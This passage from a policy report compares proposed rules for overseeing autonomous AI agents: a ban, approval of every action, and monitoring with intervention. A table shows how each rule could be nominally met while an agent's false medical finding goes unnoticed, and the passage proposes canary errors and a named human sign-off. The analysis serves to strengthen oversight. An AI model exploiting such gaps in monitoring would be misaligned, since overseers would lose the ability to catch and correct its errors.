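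### The disagreement over mandates

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) take the most restrictive position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. As an example, they cite a 1980 incident in which American computers wrongly indicated a massive Soviet missile attack, and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. They see benefits in less autonomous agents and want developers to keep people in control of them.

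In their later paper, Mitchell and colleagues add a more practical reason. They argue that people need to assess an agent's actions while it runs, because reviewing outputs misses some errors and no test before release can cover everything a flexible agent might do. This is a good argument against relying on the morning report alone. However, the same paper explains at length why people do this kind of assessment badly, which is awkward for its argument.

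Anthropic opposes rules that would make people approve every action an agent takes. Its study of agent autonomy argues that such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that what matters is whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. But Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that less human oversight gives agents more room to misread what users want.

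Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and it also tries to shape the law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates thought a bill the company had drafted would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. But the independent surveys described earlier also found that many people approve actions without close review, so Anthropic's argument about approvals doesn't rest only on its own data.

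An inspector would have to check different things under a ban, under compulsory approval and under the rule that Anthropic prefers.

| Rule | What an inspector could check | How an organisation could comply and still miss the false finding |
|---|---|---|
| No fully autonomous agents | Whether the product can run without a person's control | It keeps a person nominally in control who never looks at the data |
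| A person approves every action | Whether the log has an approval for each action | Someone clicks "approve" on the command that misreads the 99s |
| People can monitor and intervene | Whether the logs are readable, the stop button works and someone is on duty | The person on duty sees nothing unusual, because the run finishes normally |

The second rule is the easiest to inspect and probably the easiest to satisfy without improving anything. The effect of a ban depends heavily on how it defines what is banned. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues put agents that write and run new code at the top of their scale of autonomy, which would include Kosmos and autoresearch. A ban would also be hard to enforce on free software such as OpenClaw, which people run on their own computers.

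The rule Anthropic prefers is the vaguest of the three, and a company could claim to meet it even when no one is awake to watch the agent. An inspector could make it stricter by planting errors, like the canaries described earlier, and timing how long someone takes to stop the agent. For research, these errors should include an analytical mistake as well as a dangerous command.

A narrower rule would have been more useful to the health institute than any of these. It would require a named person to check a medical finding against the data before the agent could publish it. This would add one approval a night instead of hundreds, and the inspector could ask that person to explain the finding and show the supporting data.
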